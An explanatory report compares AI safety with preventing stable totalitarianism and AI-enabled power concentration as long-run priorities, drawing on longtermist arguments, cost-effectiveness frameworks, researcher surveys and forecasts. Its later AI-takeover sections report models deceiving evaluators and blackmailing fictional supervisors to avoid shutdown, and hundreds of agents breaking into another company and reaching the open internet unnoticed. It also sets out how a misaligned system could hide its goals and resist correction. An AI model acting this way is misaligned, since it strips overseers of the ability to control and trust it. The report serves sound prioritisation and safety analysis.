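# AI safety compared with preventing totalitarian lock-in and other long-run priorities

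## What is being compared, and by which criteria

People who choose what to work on by its effect on the very long-run future, centuries or even millions of years from now, have to decide which danger to address first. A donor with $10 million or a graduate choosing a career could support AI safety, which is work to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep those systems from taking control. They could instead work to prevent a lasting tyranny, or a future in which a handful of people use AI to make the important decisions for everyone else. Many people who have faced this choice name AI safety as their best guess, while others think the danger from people matters as much or more.

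### The outcomes at stake

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of at least some of our choices today. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends a demanding version. It claims that in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near term. These decisions include how a society spends its money and which career a person picks. The paper takes the far future to start perhaps a hundred years from now.

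The view relies on the size of the future. Thornley's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, gives a simple calculation. If there is only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number of future lives is already 100 trillion.

Greaves and MacAskill give the example of Adam, a graduate who could train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They argue that he does more good in expectation in AI safety. But this compares AI safety with fighting poverty now, so someone can accept every step of the argument and still not know which of two long-run dangers to put first. The donor and the graduate in this report are in that position.

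The dangers in question are existential catastrophes: human extinction, or another irreversible outcome of similar badness. Extinction needs no explaining. The others do.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems, which do not reliably pursue the goals their makers or users want, gain lasting control over humanity's future. In the version Greaves and MacAskill retell, a system with human-level ability redesigns itself until it far exceeds human ability. It gathers resources and protects itself, because both help with almost any aim, and finally eliminates people or permanently suppresses them.

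In stable totalitarianism, a human regime takes that place. According to the EA Forum's *Totalitarianism*, a reference entry on a discussion site about how to do the most good, a totalitarian government controls virtually every aspect of individual life, usually through a single party, an official ideology and widespread terror. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours emphasises complete, enforced subservience to the state. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* counts such a regime as stable if it stays in power for centuries or millennia. To ruin the entire future, the regime would have to emerge, come to dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. For example, a dictator could put an AI system in charge of his army, police and surveillance network, with orders to go on enforcing his ideology. After his death, the system could continue to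 follow those orders by keeping many copies of itself, correcting errors in its own code and moving to new hardware when the old wears out.

Extreme power concentration is a small group's unchecked control over important decisions, whether or not the result is totalitarian. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes how AI could bring this about by giving a few people command of enormous AI workforces, so that they would no longer need everyone else's cooperation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she gives an example that looks nothing like a police state, in which the United States still holds elections. Biased AI systems run by large technology companies help choose the candidates, who compete over who will hand out the most because nobody has a job. People go along with this because they are getting rich. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone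 else hears and believes.

No one in that second story lives in terror, and some of its citizens may never notice that anything has happened. Totalitarianism and concentrated power overlap, but neither category contains the other. A dictator who rules the whole planet falls under both. Hadshar's oligarchs concentrate power without demanding complete subservience. 80,000 Hours includes a scenario in which a totalitarian government entrenches itself permanently in one large country, while many people could still share the important decisions for the rest of the world. So an argument that totalitarianism is improbable does not show that concentrated power in general is improbable, and evidence that power will concentrate is not enough to show that people will live in terror.

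All of these would be cases of lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power stay fixed for an extremely long time.

### Persistent states

Most effects of most actions fade, or "wash out", over time. Greaves and MacAskill use an abstract structure to explain how a donation made now could have effects that last.

Start with every state the whole world could be in at a single instant, down to the finest detail. History is a path through that space of possibilities. Now mark off a region of the space. The region is a persistent state if a world inside it will, in expectation, stay inside it for an extremely long time. Plenty can go on changing within the region. "No humans exist" covers countless arrangements of forests and oceans. Influence that lasts then requires four things:

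1. There are at least two persistent states, and they differ a great deal in value.
2. The world has not yet entered any of them.
3. It might settle into one or another in the foreseeable future.
4. Something that people can do now changes the odds of ending up in a better one rather than a worse one.

Some invented numbers show why this is powerful. Suppose two such states would each last a million years, and a project raises the chance of the better one from 50% to 50.01%. In expectation, the project replaces a hundred years of the worse state with a hundred years of the better one. This effect would last even if the organisation behind the project closed, because the state itself would persist.

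Extinction is a persistent state almost by definition, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. Greaves and MacAskill count humanity's survival as a persistent state too, because its expected duration is vast. The second condition fails if read strictly, because humanity exists and the world is therefore already in the better state. This seems easy to repair, since what matters is that the world could still pass into the worse state and that people can make this less likely.

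An AI takeover counts as a persistent state if the systems in charge can keep control. They could copy themselves as easily as people copy software today, they would not age, and they could monitor every part of society. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the systems' control could last as long as civilisation does. The value of the resulting world would depend heavily on the systems' goals, so "AI in control" covers several persistent states, some much worse than others.

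The paper describes permanent tyranny in what it calls entrenchment scenarios. An authoritarian country builds superintelligence first (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain) and has enough of a lead to dominate the world. An AI police force prevents rebellions and an AI army removes the possibility of a coup. Before he dies, the leader hands control to an AI successor with his own goals. He might write those goals into it directly, let it learn them from his speech and behaviour, or have a computer emulate his scanned brain. Concentrated power can be entrenched in the same way without terror. In that case, the same people or systems keep making the decisions. Hadshar thinks this might last because strikes and uprisings become less effective once machines do the work and the fighting.

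Extinction is permanent, but it is less certain that a regime would last, because that depends on technology nobody has yet built and on successors continuing to want the same thing. Extinction would also end the population, whereas a ruling AI or an entrenched dictator might well want a huge one, because settling the stars helps with a wide variety of goals. Preventing such a regime would therefore mostly affect how good future lives are, and have less effect on how many there are.

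None of this ranks the dangers. In their main text, Greaves and MacAskill treat takeover and entrenchment as two worries about one technology, and their cost-effectiveness figures cover AI-driven catastrophe as a whole. They mention the risk of a totalitarian world government from other causes only in a footnote, as another area one might consider. To choose between the options, the donor needs a way to compare problems.

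### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

What the donor wants to know is how much good an extra dollar does. That is hard to estimate in one go, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three quantities that people can estimate separately. (Other authors say importance for scale, and tractability for solvability.)

| Criterion | Question | Ratio |
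|---|---|---|
| Scale | How good would it be to solve the problem? | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Solvability | If direct effort doubled, how much of the problem would that solve? | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How few resources already go to the problem? | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

Multiplying the ratios cancels their middle terms, as the essay *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* notes, and leaves the good done per extra dollar.

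This invented example illustrates the units. Problems A and B are possible catastrophes that would be equally bad, and neither stands for AI safety or tyranny. The good done is measured by how many percentage points the risk falls.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe this century | 2% | 0.5% |
| Present spending per year | $100 million | $20 million |
| Share of the problem that doubled spending would solve | 1% | 1% |
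| Scale: points of risk removed per 1% solved | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Solvability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra $1 million | 1 | 5 |
| Product: points of risk removed per extra $1 million | 0.0002 | 0.00025 |

With $10 million, the donor can lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 50,000 through problem A or by 1 in 40,000 through problem B. B ranks higher even though it is only a quarter as likely, because it is five times more neglected. If doubling the effort on B would solve only half a percent of it, B's figure drops to 1 in 80,000 and A ranks higher, so neither probability nor neglectedness settles the ranking by itself.

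The calculation also divides the benefit of a doubling equally among the added dollars. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling achieves about as much as the last, and the early dollars achieve the most. On that assumption, B's original lead of 25% shrinks to about 6%.

80,000 Hours would not draw a conclusion from either gap. Its scoring system is logarithmic, so scores are added instead of multiplied, and two extra points mean ten times the effect. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems differ by four points or more, which is at least a factor of a hundred. It calls a difference of three points or less, up to a factor of about thirty, a close call, and it advises taking the totals with "a lot of salt".

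The comparison also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. A narrow, well-chosen problem tends to score higher than a broad one, as malaria does against "global health", so comparing "AI takeover" with "authoritarianism" favors AI takeover before anything has been estimated. It is also hard to decide which resources to count. Armies, courts and diplomats already do a great deal to hold tyranny back, though hardly any of them have a thousand-year regime in mind. 80,000 Hours conventionally counts only direct effort under neglectedness, then lowers solvability to account for indirect effort, since others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. This works as long as the solvability adjustment is not left out.

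*Against neglectedness*, an essay responding to the framework, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The best reason for caution is that a problem's neglect counts in its favour only when returns diminish, meaning that the people already working on a problem take the easiest opportunities first. If every extra dollar achieved as much as the one before, a donor could not use the amount already spent to judge what the next dollar would achieve.

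### Significance, persistence and contingency

Using the ratios above requires knowing how good it would be to solve the problem, which is most of the difficulty for a danger whose effects might last a million years. MacAskill, who is also a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, offers a second set of criteria for judging this in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Significance is how much value a state of affairs adds or destroys per unit of time. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much it depends on the event in question, since it might have come about anyway.

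MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give these ideas exact definitions. Let *V* be the total value that some feature of the world contributes and *T* the time for which it lasts, both on the assumption that the event happens. Let Δ*V* and Δ*T* be the differences that the event makes to them. Then:

- significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*
- persistence = *T*
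- contingency = Δ*T* / *T*

When significance, persistence and contingency are multiplied, everything cancels except Δ*V*, the difference the event makes to value. In the paper's small example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It is present only in periods two and three without the event, but in all four with it. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average over the two added periods. The product is 9, the same as adding the 1 and the 8 directly.

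Contingency is the easiest factor to forget. In a hypothetical case, a coup installs a brutal regime that lasts 1,000 years. Had the coup failed, a rival faction would have set up an equally brutal regime a century later, and it would have fallen on the same date. Persistence is 1,000 years, but contingency is only 0.1, so stopping the coup would spare the world 100 years of tyranny rather than 1,000. The same applies to AI takeover, where a company that declines to build a dangerous system achieves little if a competitor builds the same system six months later.

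Nobody knows these quantities for the far future, so MacAskill and colleagues also give versions that use expected value and expected duration. They warn against averaging each factor separately and multiplying the averages, which would understate the harm if, for instance, the longest-lasting regimes also tended to be the cruellest. They also sketch a variant that treats the probability that the feature appears as a separate factor. This variant suits the subject well because much of the argument over tyranny concerns whether it will happen, and only then how long it would last.

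The two sets of criteria can be used together. Significance, persistence and contingency help to estimate a problem's scale, but the donor must still judge how solvable and neglected it is.

### What a best guess claims

Somebody who calls AI safety their best guess is claiming that, on present evidence, the next unit of money or work seems to do the most expected good there. This claim about the margin leaves open what share of the world's resources the problem deserves in total, and it can stop being true as money arrives. Greaves and MacAskill limit their own thesis in the same way. They are not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects, and claim only that the world clearly spends far less than that now.

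A best guess is also provisional, so the donor doesn't have to choose a danger now. She could pay for research into which one deserves priority, or invest the $10 million until a better opportunity comes along. Greaves and MacAskill think both options can be worth more than acting directly, provided that whoever decides later takes the research findings into account.

People who accept the same ranking may still have reason to work on different problems. 80,000 Hours advises a large group of people to spread out over several problems, with each member considering where they have an advantage over the others. Personal fit could decide the graduate's choice. Within a field, the best performers often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and 80,000 Hours allows up to four points for personal fit, as large as the gap it needs to confidently rank one problem above another. A graduate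 who is talented at constitutional law but not at machine learning may do more good on the lower-ranked problem. Fit matters less to the donor, because her talents don't affect how much good her money does.

Hadshar separates how pressing a problem is from who should work on it. She ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, but advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, because the field is young and a clumsy effort could backfire. She thinks working on it is probably the best option for the few people who are well placed to do so.

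## The case for putting AI takeover first

People who rank AI takeover above other long-run dangers usually argue that it is fairly likely, that nobody could undo it, that researchers could put more money to good use, and that hardly anyone worked on it for a long time. They can agree that a permanent tyranny would be terrible and still think the next dollar or career does more good when it goes toward preventing takeover.

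### How a takeover could come about

80,000 Hours makes the argument at length in its 2025 profile on power-seeking AI, which staff member Zershaaneh introduced on the EA Forum. The argument goes roughly as follows.

Companies will probably build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, because a system that can run a project for months is worth more than one that answers questions. Developers can't reliably choose those goals. They train a neural network rather than designing it line by line, so it may learn a goal that matches the intended one in testing but departs from it later. Since resources help with almost any goal, a system with the wrong one has a reason to gather them and to hide what it is doing from anyone who might stop it. Sufficiently capable systems could succeed. Developers might release them despite the danger, because a company that waits may lose its market to a faster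 competitor.

Each step can fail. Systems with long-term goals may turn out to be easy to train well, or people may notice the trouble early and stop. 80,000 Hours treats the conclusion as a serious possibility, while others are much more confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Yudkowsky refuses to put a percentage on the risk. He thinks the book's title describes what will happen if companies build superhuman AI with present methods.

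Work to prevent an AI takeover has to be done beforehand, because the systems in control would resist correction afterwards. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes and changing the next design, but a takeover would leave no chance to do that. A dictator with an AI police force would resist correction too, so irreversibility is a reason to put both dangers ahead of ones the world could recover from. The case for putting AI takeover ahead of tyranny has to rest on how likely each is and what money spent on preventing it can achieve.

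Greaves and MacAskill say money can pay for technical research at universities, non-profits such as MIRI and AI companies, and for policy work, especially to get countries and companies to cooperate instead of racing. Graduates can apply for jobs in either today. The value of more technical research depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, companies will solve it without the donor's help. If MIRI is right that present methods lead to disaster, research that refines those methods achieves little, and her money should go towards slowing development down. Extra research money does the most good if the problem is hard but solvable in the time available.

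### What a billion dollars might achieve

Greaves and MacAskill quantify this case. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they start with expert opinion. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, such as extinction. Participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks had given the same median. Greaves and MacAskill summarise expert judgment as 1–10%, then use a much lower figure they consider highly conservative.

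The calculation has four steps:

1. The chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century is at least 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur.
3. The billion therefore lowers existential risk by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.
4. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion.

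Multiplying this by the expected number of future lives gives the value of spending $100. Greaves and MacAskill compare that value with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect against malaria and save about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

| Expected future lives | Equivalent lives saved per $100 | Multiple of bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion |
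| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 4,000 |

The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth, with ten billion lives per century, for about as long as a typical mammal species survives. AI safety work is still far more effective than bednets under these assumptions.

The huge numbers in the first row don't help the donor choose between AI takeover and tyranny. If both would destroy the same amount of value, she has to multiply both by the same number of future lives, which cancels out. She can use the reduction in risk, which is 1 in 10 million for her $10 million. That figure depends on two guesses. Greaves and MacAskill support the first, the 0.1%, with surveys, but they offer only their own judgment for the second, that a billion dollars prevents 1% of catastrophes. If the true share is a tenth of that, the benefit is also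 a tenth as large.

The 0.1% also combines takeover with entrenchment, and the billion dollars covers both research and policy. Suppose, for illustration, that entrenchment made up a third of the risk. The chance of a takeover would then be about 0.067%, but the donor still couldn't tell which part of the risk a dollar would reduce more. The footnote on totalitarian world government doesn't help her, because it gives no probability or cost. The calculation makes a good case for working on AI, but it doesn't show that AI safety should come before stopping people from using AI to seize power.

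### What AI researchers believe

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely AI progress is to wipe out humanity or leave it with a similarly lasting and severe loss of power, a question reprinted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

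AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The fullest account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. On the same general question, the median answer had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

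Respondents' views changed less than the median's doubling from 5% to 10% suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, and in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, had already given 10% or more. A fairly small group moving from 5% to 10% was therefore enough to double the median, while the mean rose by only two percentage points.

The spread of the estimates matters more to the donor than their movement. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the quartiles in the 2024 survey were 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair description, but the disagreement does little to weaken the Greaves and MacAskill calculation, which requires a chance of only 0.1%. Three-quarters of the respondents gave a chance of 1% or more, at least ten times that figure.

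AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% led to a response. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The wording of the extinction question seems to matter little. AI Impacts has used four versions, and the answers were similar, according to its *FAQ*. Wording mattered much more elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Since their answers to two such closely related questions were 56 years apart, respondents probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

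The question is also broader than AI takeover. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI could answer 10% without worrying about misaligned systems. When AI Impacts asked researchers about particular scenarios for the next thirty years, 46% considered a powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern, and roughly 70% said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

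Other panels show a similar pattern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Power centralization (23.5%) came slightly ahead of dangerous capabilities (21.6%). The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Most of them saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, but 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible.

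None of this directly contradicts the case for putting AI takeover first. A government can monitor its citizens with AI for twenty years and then fall, so a researcher may reasonably worry more about surveillance in this generation and still think takeover is the bigger threat to the far future. But it does mean supporters of AI safety can't claim that AI researchers as a group put takeover first, only that most researchers consider an irreversible catastrophe a real possibility.

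### Why forecasters give lower numbers

People who know how to build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting the future, so the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the two groups spent months trying to change each other's minds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the experts' resulting median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as near 3%. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%, and the debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

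In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

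| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. So two people who agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be can still rank the problem very differently if they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

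Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, higher than the experts' 62%. The tournament's large gap between the two groups was over extinction. A forecaster who starts from the historical record sees that technologies have often killed people but never wiped out humanity, and will want strong evidence before predicting that AI will. An expert who starts from the mechanism, a system that is smarter than its makers and pursues different goals, sees less reason for the damage to stop at a few thousand deaths.

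The panel's written explanations suggest that forecasters also disagreed about how the world would react. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. People have dealt with many dangerous technologies this way, but it works only if the smaller disasters come first and governments respond quickly enough. According to the takeover argument, a deceptive system would avoid giving such a warning.

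Selection bias probably raises the experts' estimates. Greaves and MacAskill expect it to affect surveys of people who chose to work on existential risk, but to have little or no effect on a general survey of AI researchers. In an extreme example, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event began, and their median estimate was in the 40–60% range. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that people could check within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to events in 2100. It seems reasonable to give both groups some weight, which still leaves the chance of catastrophe well above 0.1%.

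These forecasts also need care in this comparison, because the table wouldn't count a takeover in which AI systems gained permanent control without mass killing, but might count a war fought with AI weapons.

In September 2026, several people who work on AI publicly gave much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at over 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave an estimate of about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave one of 70% within three years if governments don't regulate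 and companies don't slow down together (Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

These people know the systems well, but they spoke up because they were alarmed, and colleagues who were not alarmed had less reason to publish a number. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, said 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in which three mathematics professors put the risk before 2050 at 60–80%, others found the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give a figure.

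### Whether alignment is going well

The most important recent objection is that the theory of AI takeover has had time to be tested and hasn't done well. Early writing about takeover often imagined a machine that would carry out a badly worded instruction with catastrophic results. The systems companies have built learn from human writing and usually understand what a request means. Businesses trust them to answer email and make sales calls, despite some errors. According to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr, the people predicting catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before summer 2026. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown.

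Supporters of AI safety reply that good behaviour from today's systems is weak evidence about later ones, because a system with a hidden goal would have good reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to stop. But this reply seems to leave no observation that could count against their theory, since both helpful and harmful systems would confirm it.

Researchers have been studying AI systems that are too weak to take over, looking for the individual behaviours a takeover would require, and they have found some. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of models trying to deceive the people evaluating them and, in simulations, trying to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Zershaaneh says such evidence gives "some support" to the worry about power-seeking but is "far from definitive". Experimenters built those scenarios, and a model that resorts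 to blackmail when it has few other options may behave differently in ordinary use.

The incidents of summer 2026 were harder to dismiss because they affected real companies. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. The Los Angeles Times put the number of agents (AI systems that act on their own) at 700. Insider.gr reported that OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

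Several steps in the takeover argument look stronger after these incidents. The agents worked together to break rules in pursuit of a goal, and the people responsible didn't notice at the time. The step about long-term aims remains untested. According to the Los Angeles Times, the agents broke in to solve a problem, which is very different from trying to gain lasting control over anything. The incidents are good evidence that companies can't yet keep capable systems within bounds, but much weaker evidence that those systems would take over if they could. They also undermine the claim that alignment has turned out to be easy.

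Later models may not settle the question soon. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics, quoted by Insider.gr, notes that OpenAI describes its latest model as safer than earlier ones, but that the model may also be less transparent. Researchers learn less from a system's good behavior if they can see less of how it reaches its decisions.

The other half of the objection concerns neglect, and here the case really has weakened. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on these risks, and it spent under $30 million a year on them. The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. Since then the risk has become front-page news, and companies have gained commercial reasons to work on it, because customers don't want agents that break into other firms' computers. The same Bloomberg analyst thinks safety is increasingly a direct constraint on the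 development of leading models.

Many researchers still want more work on AI safety. In 2016, 47% thought it deserved higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% in a similar survey, which defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% supported more safety research.

Still, an extra dollar probably achieves less now than it did in 2021, and how much less depends on how fast spending has grown. If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours thinks likely, a tenfold increase in spending would cut the value of an extra dollar to a tenth. The smallest figure in the Greaves and MacAskill calculation would fall from 100 lives per $100 to 10, still 400 times as many as bednets save for the same money. If the summer's incidents also justified doubling the probability of catastrophe, the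 figure would rise only to 20. AI safety could still easily come out ahead of global health, but it might lose its lead over another existential risk that far fewer people work on.

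## The case that stable totalitarianism is serious but less likely

Far fewer people work on stable totalitarianism than on AI safety, so an extra dollar might do more good there, depending partly on how likely such a regime is. The economist Bryan Caplan and Stephen Clare, who wrote about the danger for 80,000 Hours, both think it deserves attention but give it a low probability.

### Why earlier regimes ended

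During the twentieth century, totalitarian governments in countries such as Russia, Germany and China killed over 100 million civilians. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. He thinks they used the rest to try to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants.

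The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. In excerpts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before losing a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. If totalitarianism never lasts, it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. If these regimes ended by luck, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

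A handful of regimes can't settle this, but there is a plausible reason for successors to be milder than founders. A dictator reaches the top by eliminating people almost as ruthless as he is, and then watches for new rivals of the same kind. When he dies, few equally brutal candidates remain. *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion of the fictional treatise in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, includes this explanation from one contributor, who suggested that North Korea might differ because a family dynasty can select brutal heirs. Another contributor doubted that kinship helps a regime do this. The Kims had ruled for 76 years by 2024, so a founder's death doesn't guarantee reform.

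Caplan thinks succession is hard largely because other countries exist. If a regime lets its future leaders learn from abroad, they see people living better under freer governments and may lose faith in the system, but if it isolates them, the country falls dangerously behind its rivals. In its first profile of the problem, in 2022, 80,000 Hours gave Khrushchev's retreat from Stalinism as an example of a new leader loosening control.

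A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this dilemma, because there would be no other country to invade it or show its officials a better way to live. Governments today have some reason to treat people well because people and capital can leave, but the subjects of a world government would have nowhere to go.

If every government were totalitarian, people would have no freer society to compare with their own, even in a world of two hundred states. Rivals can also help a dictator stay in power. Orwell imagined three super-states whose endless conflict keeps all of them in power, and Caplan, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, agrees that totalitarian regimes hold on to power by making their subjects afraid of vicious foreign enemies. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies to blame. It would probably still gain more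 than it lost, because its ruler could invent traitors at home instead and would no longer face the threat of a stronger foreign army.

### What Caplan's figures imply

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also explains how particular circumstances would change his estimate.

| Circumstance | Caplan's probability |
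|---|---|
| Overall estimate | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan's estimate of the risk is 250 times higher if the world unites than if the number of countries holds steady. He therefore sees almost all the danger as coming from political unification, which is why he worries that people might create a world government to deal with other catastrophes. But the 0.1% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it is the chance of a totalitarian *world* government, which could hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are today. We can infer little from it about the chance that a single large country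 could remain totalitarian for a thousand years.

Caplan's figures also imply that the chance of unification is at most 20%. If the chance of a single world state were higher, that route alone would contribute more than 20% × 25% = 5%, his overall estimate. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than an even chance, and world government means one remaining country, his overall estimate should be above 12.5%. Unless he means a looser federation whose members stay independent, either his overall estimate is too low or he overstates the prospect of unification.

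Caplan's genetic figures come from his concern about succession. In a passage he reprints in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he imagines a ruling party that excludes people with a genetic tendency towards critical thinking, or breeds loyal citizens and raises them in state orphanages. After a while, a secret sceptic would have very little chance of reaching the top. But Caplan thinks private use of the same technology would make totalitarianism less likely, because parents who could choose for themselves would want children about as varied as they are.

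In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan wrote that of all the threats in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause, and that readers who feared for their own future because of his chapter were taking him too seriously. A 5% risk spread over a thousand years is small within one person's lifetime. Caplan is awkward to cite in favor of putting AI takeover first, because he considered tyranny unlikely but was even less worried about AI.

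### Three forces, and how AI could weaken them

Clare's 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours adds a third explanation, internal resistance, to Caplan's two. Clare argues that external competition, internal resistance and succession have together prevented any oppressive regime from surviving unchanged for much more than a century. AI could weaken each of them.

Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. A totalitarian state with much better AI than its rivals might be able to defeat them first. In the Gulf War, precision weapons and computing gave the United States an overwhelming advantage, and Clare thinks AI could produce a larger one by coordinating forces, choosing targets and disabling enemy equipment through cyberattacks. The state might also win without fighting, by threatening its rivals until they handed over critical systems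 and then monitoring their research so that nobody caught up.

**Internal resistance.** People who want to overthrow a government have to find each other, but surveillance and better lie detection could expose them before they organise. Dictators have also needed soldiers willing to fire on crowds, and soldiers have sometimes refused. Autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle. Phones and encrypted messages also help the opposition share information and organise, and nobody knows which side AI will help more.

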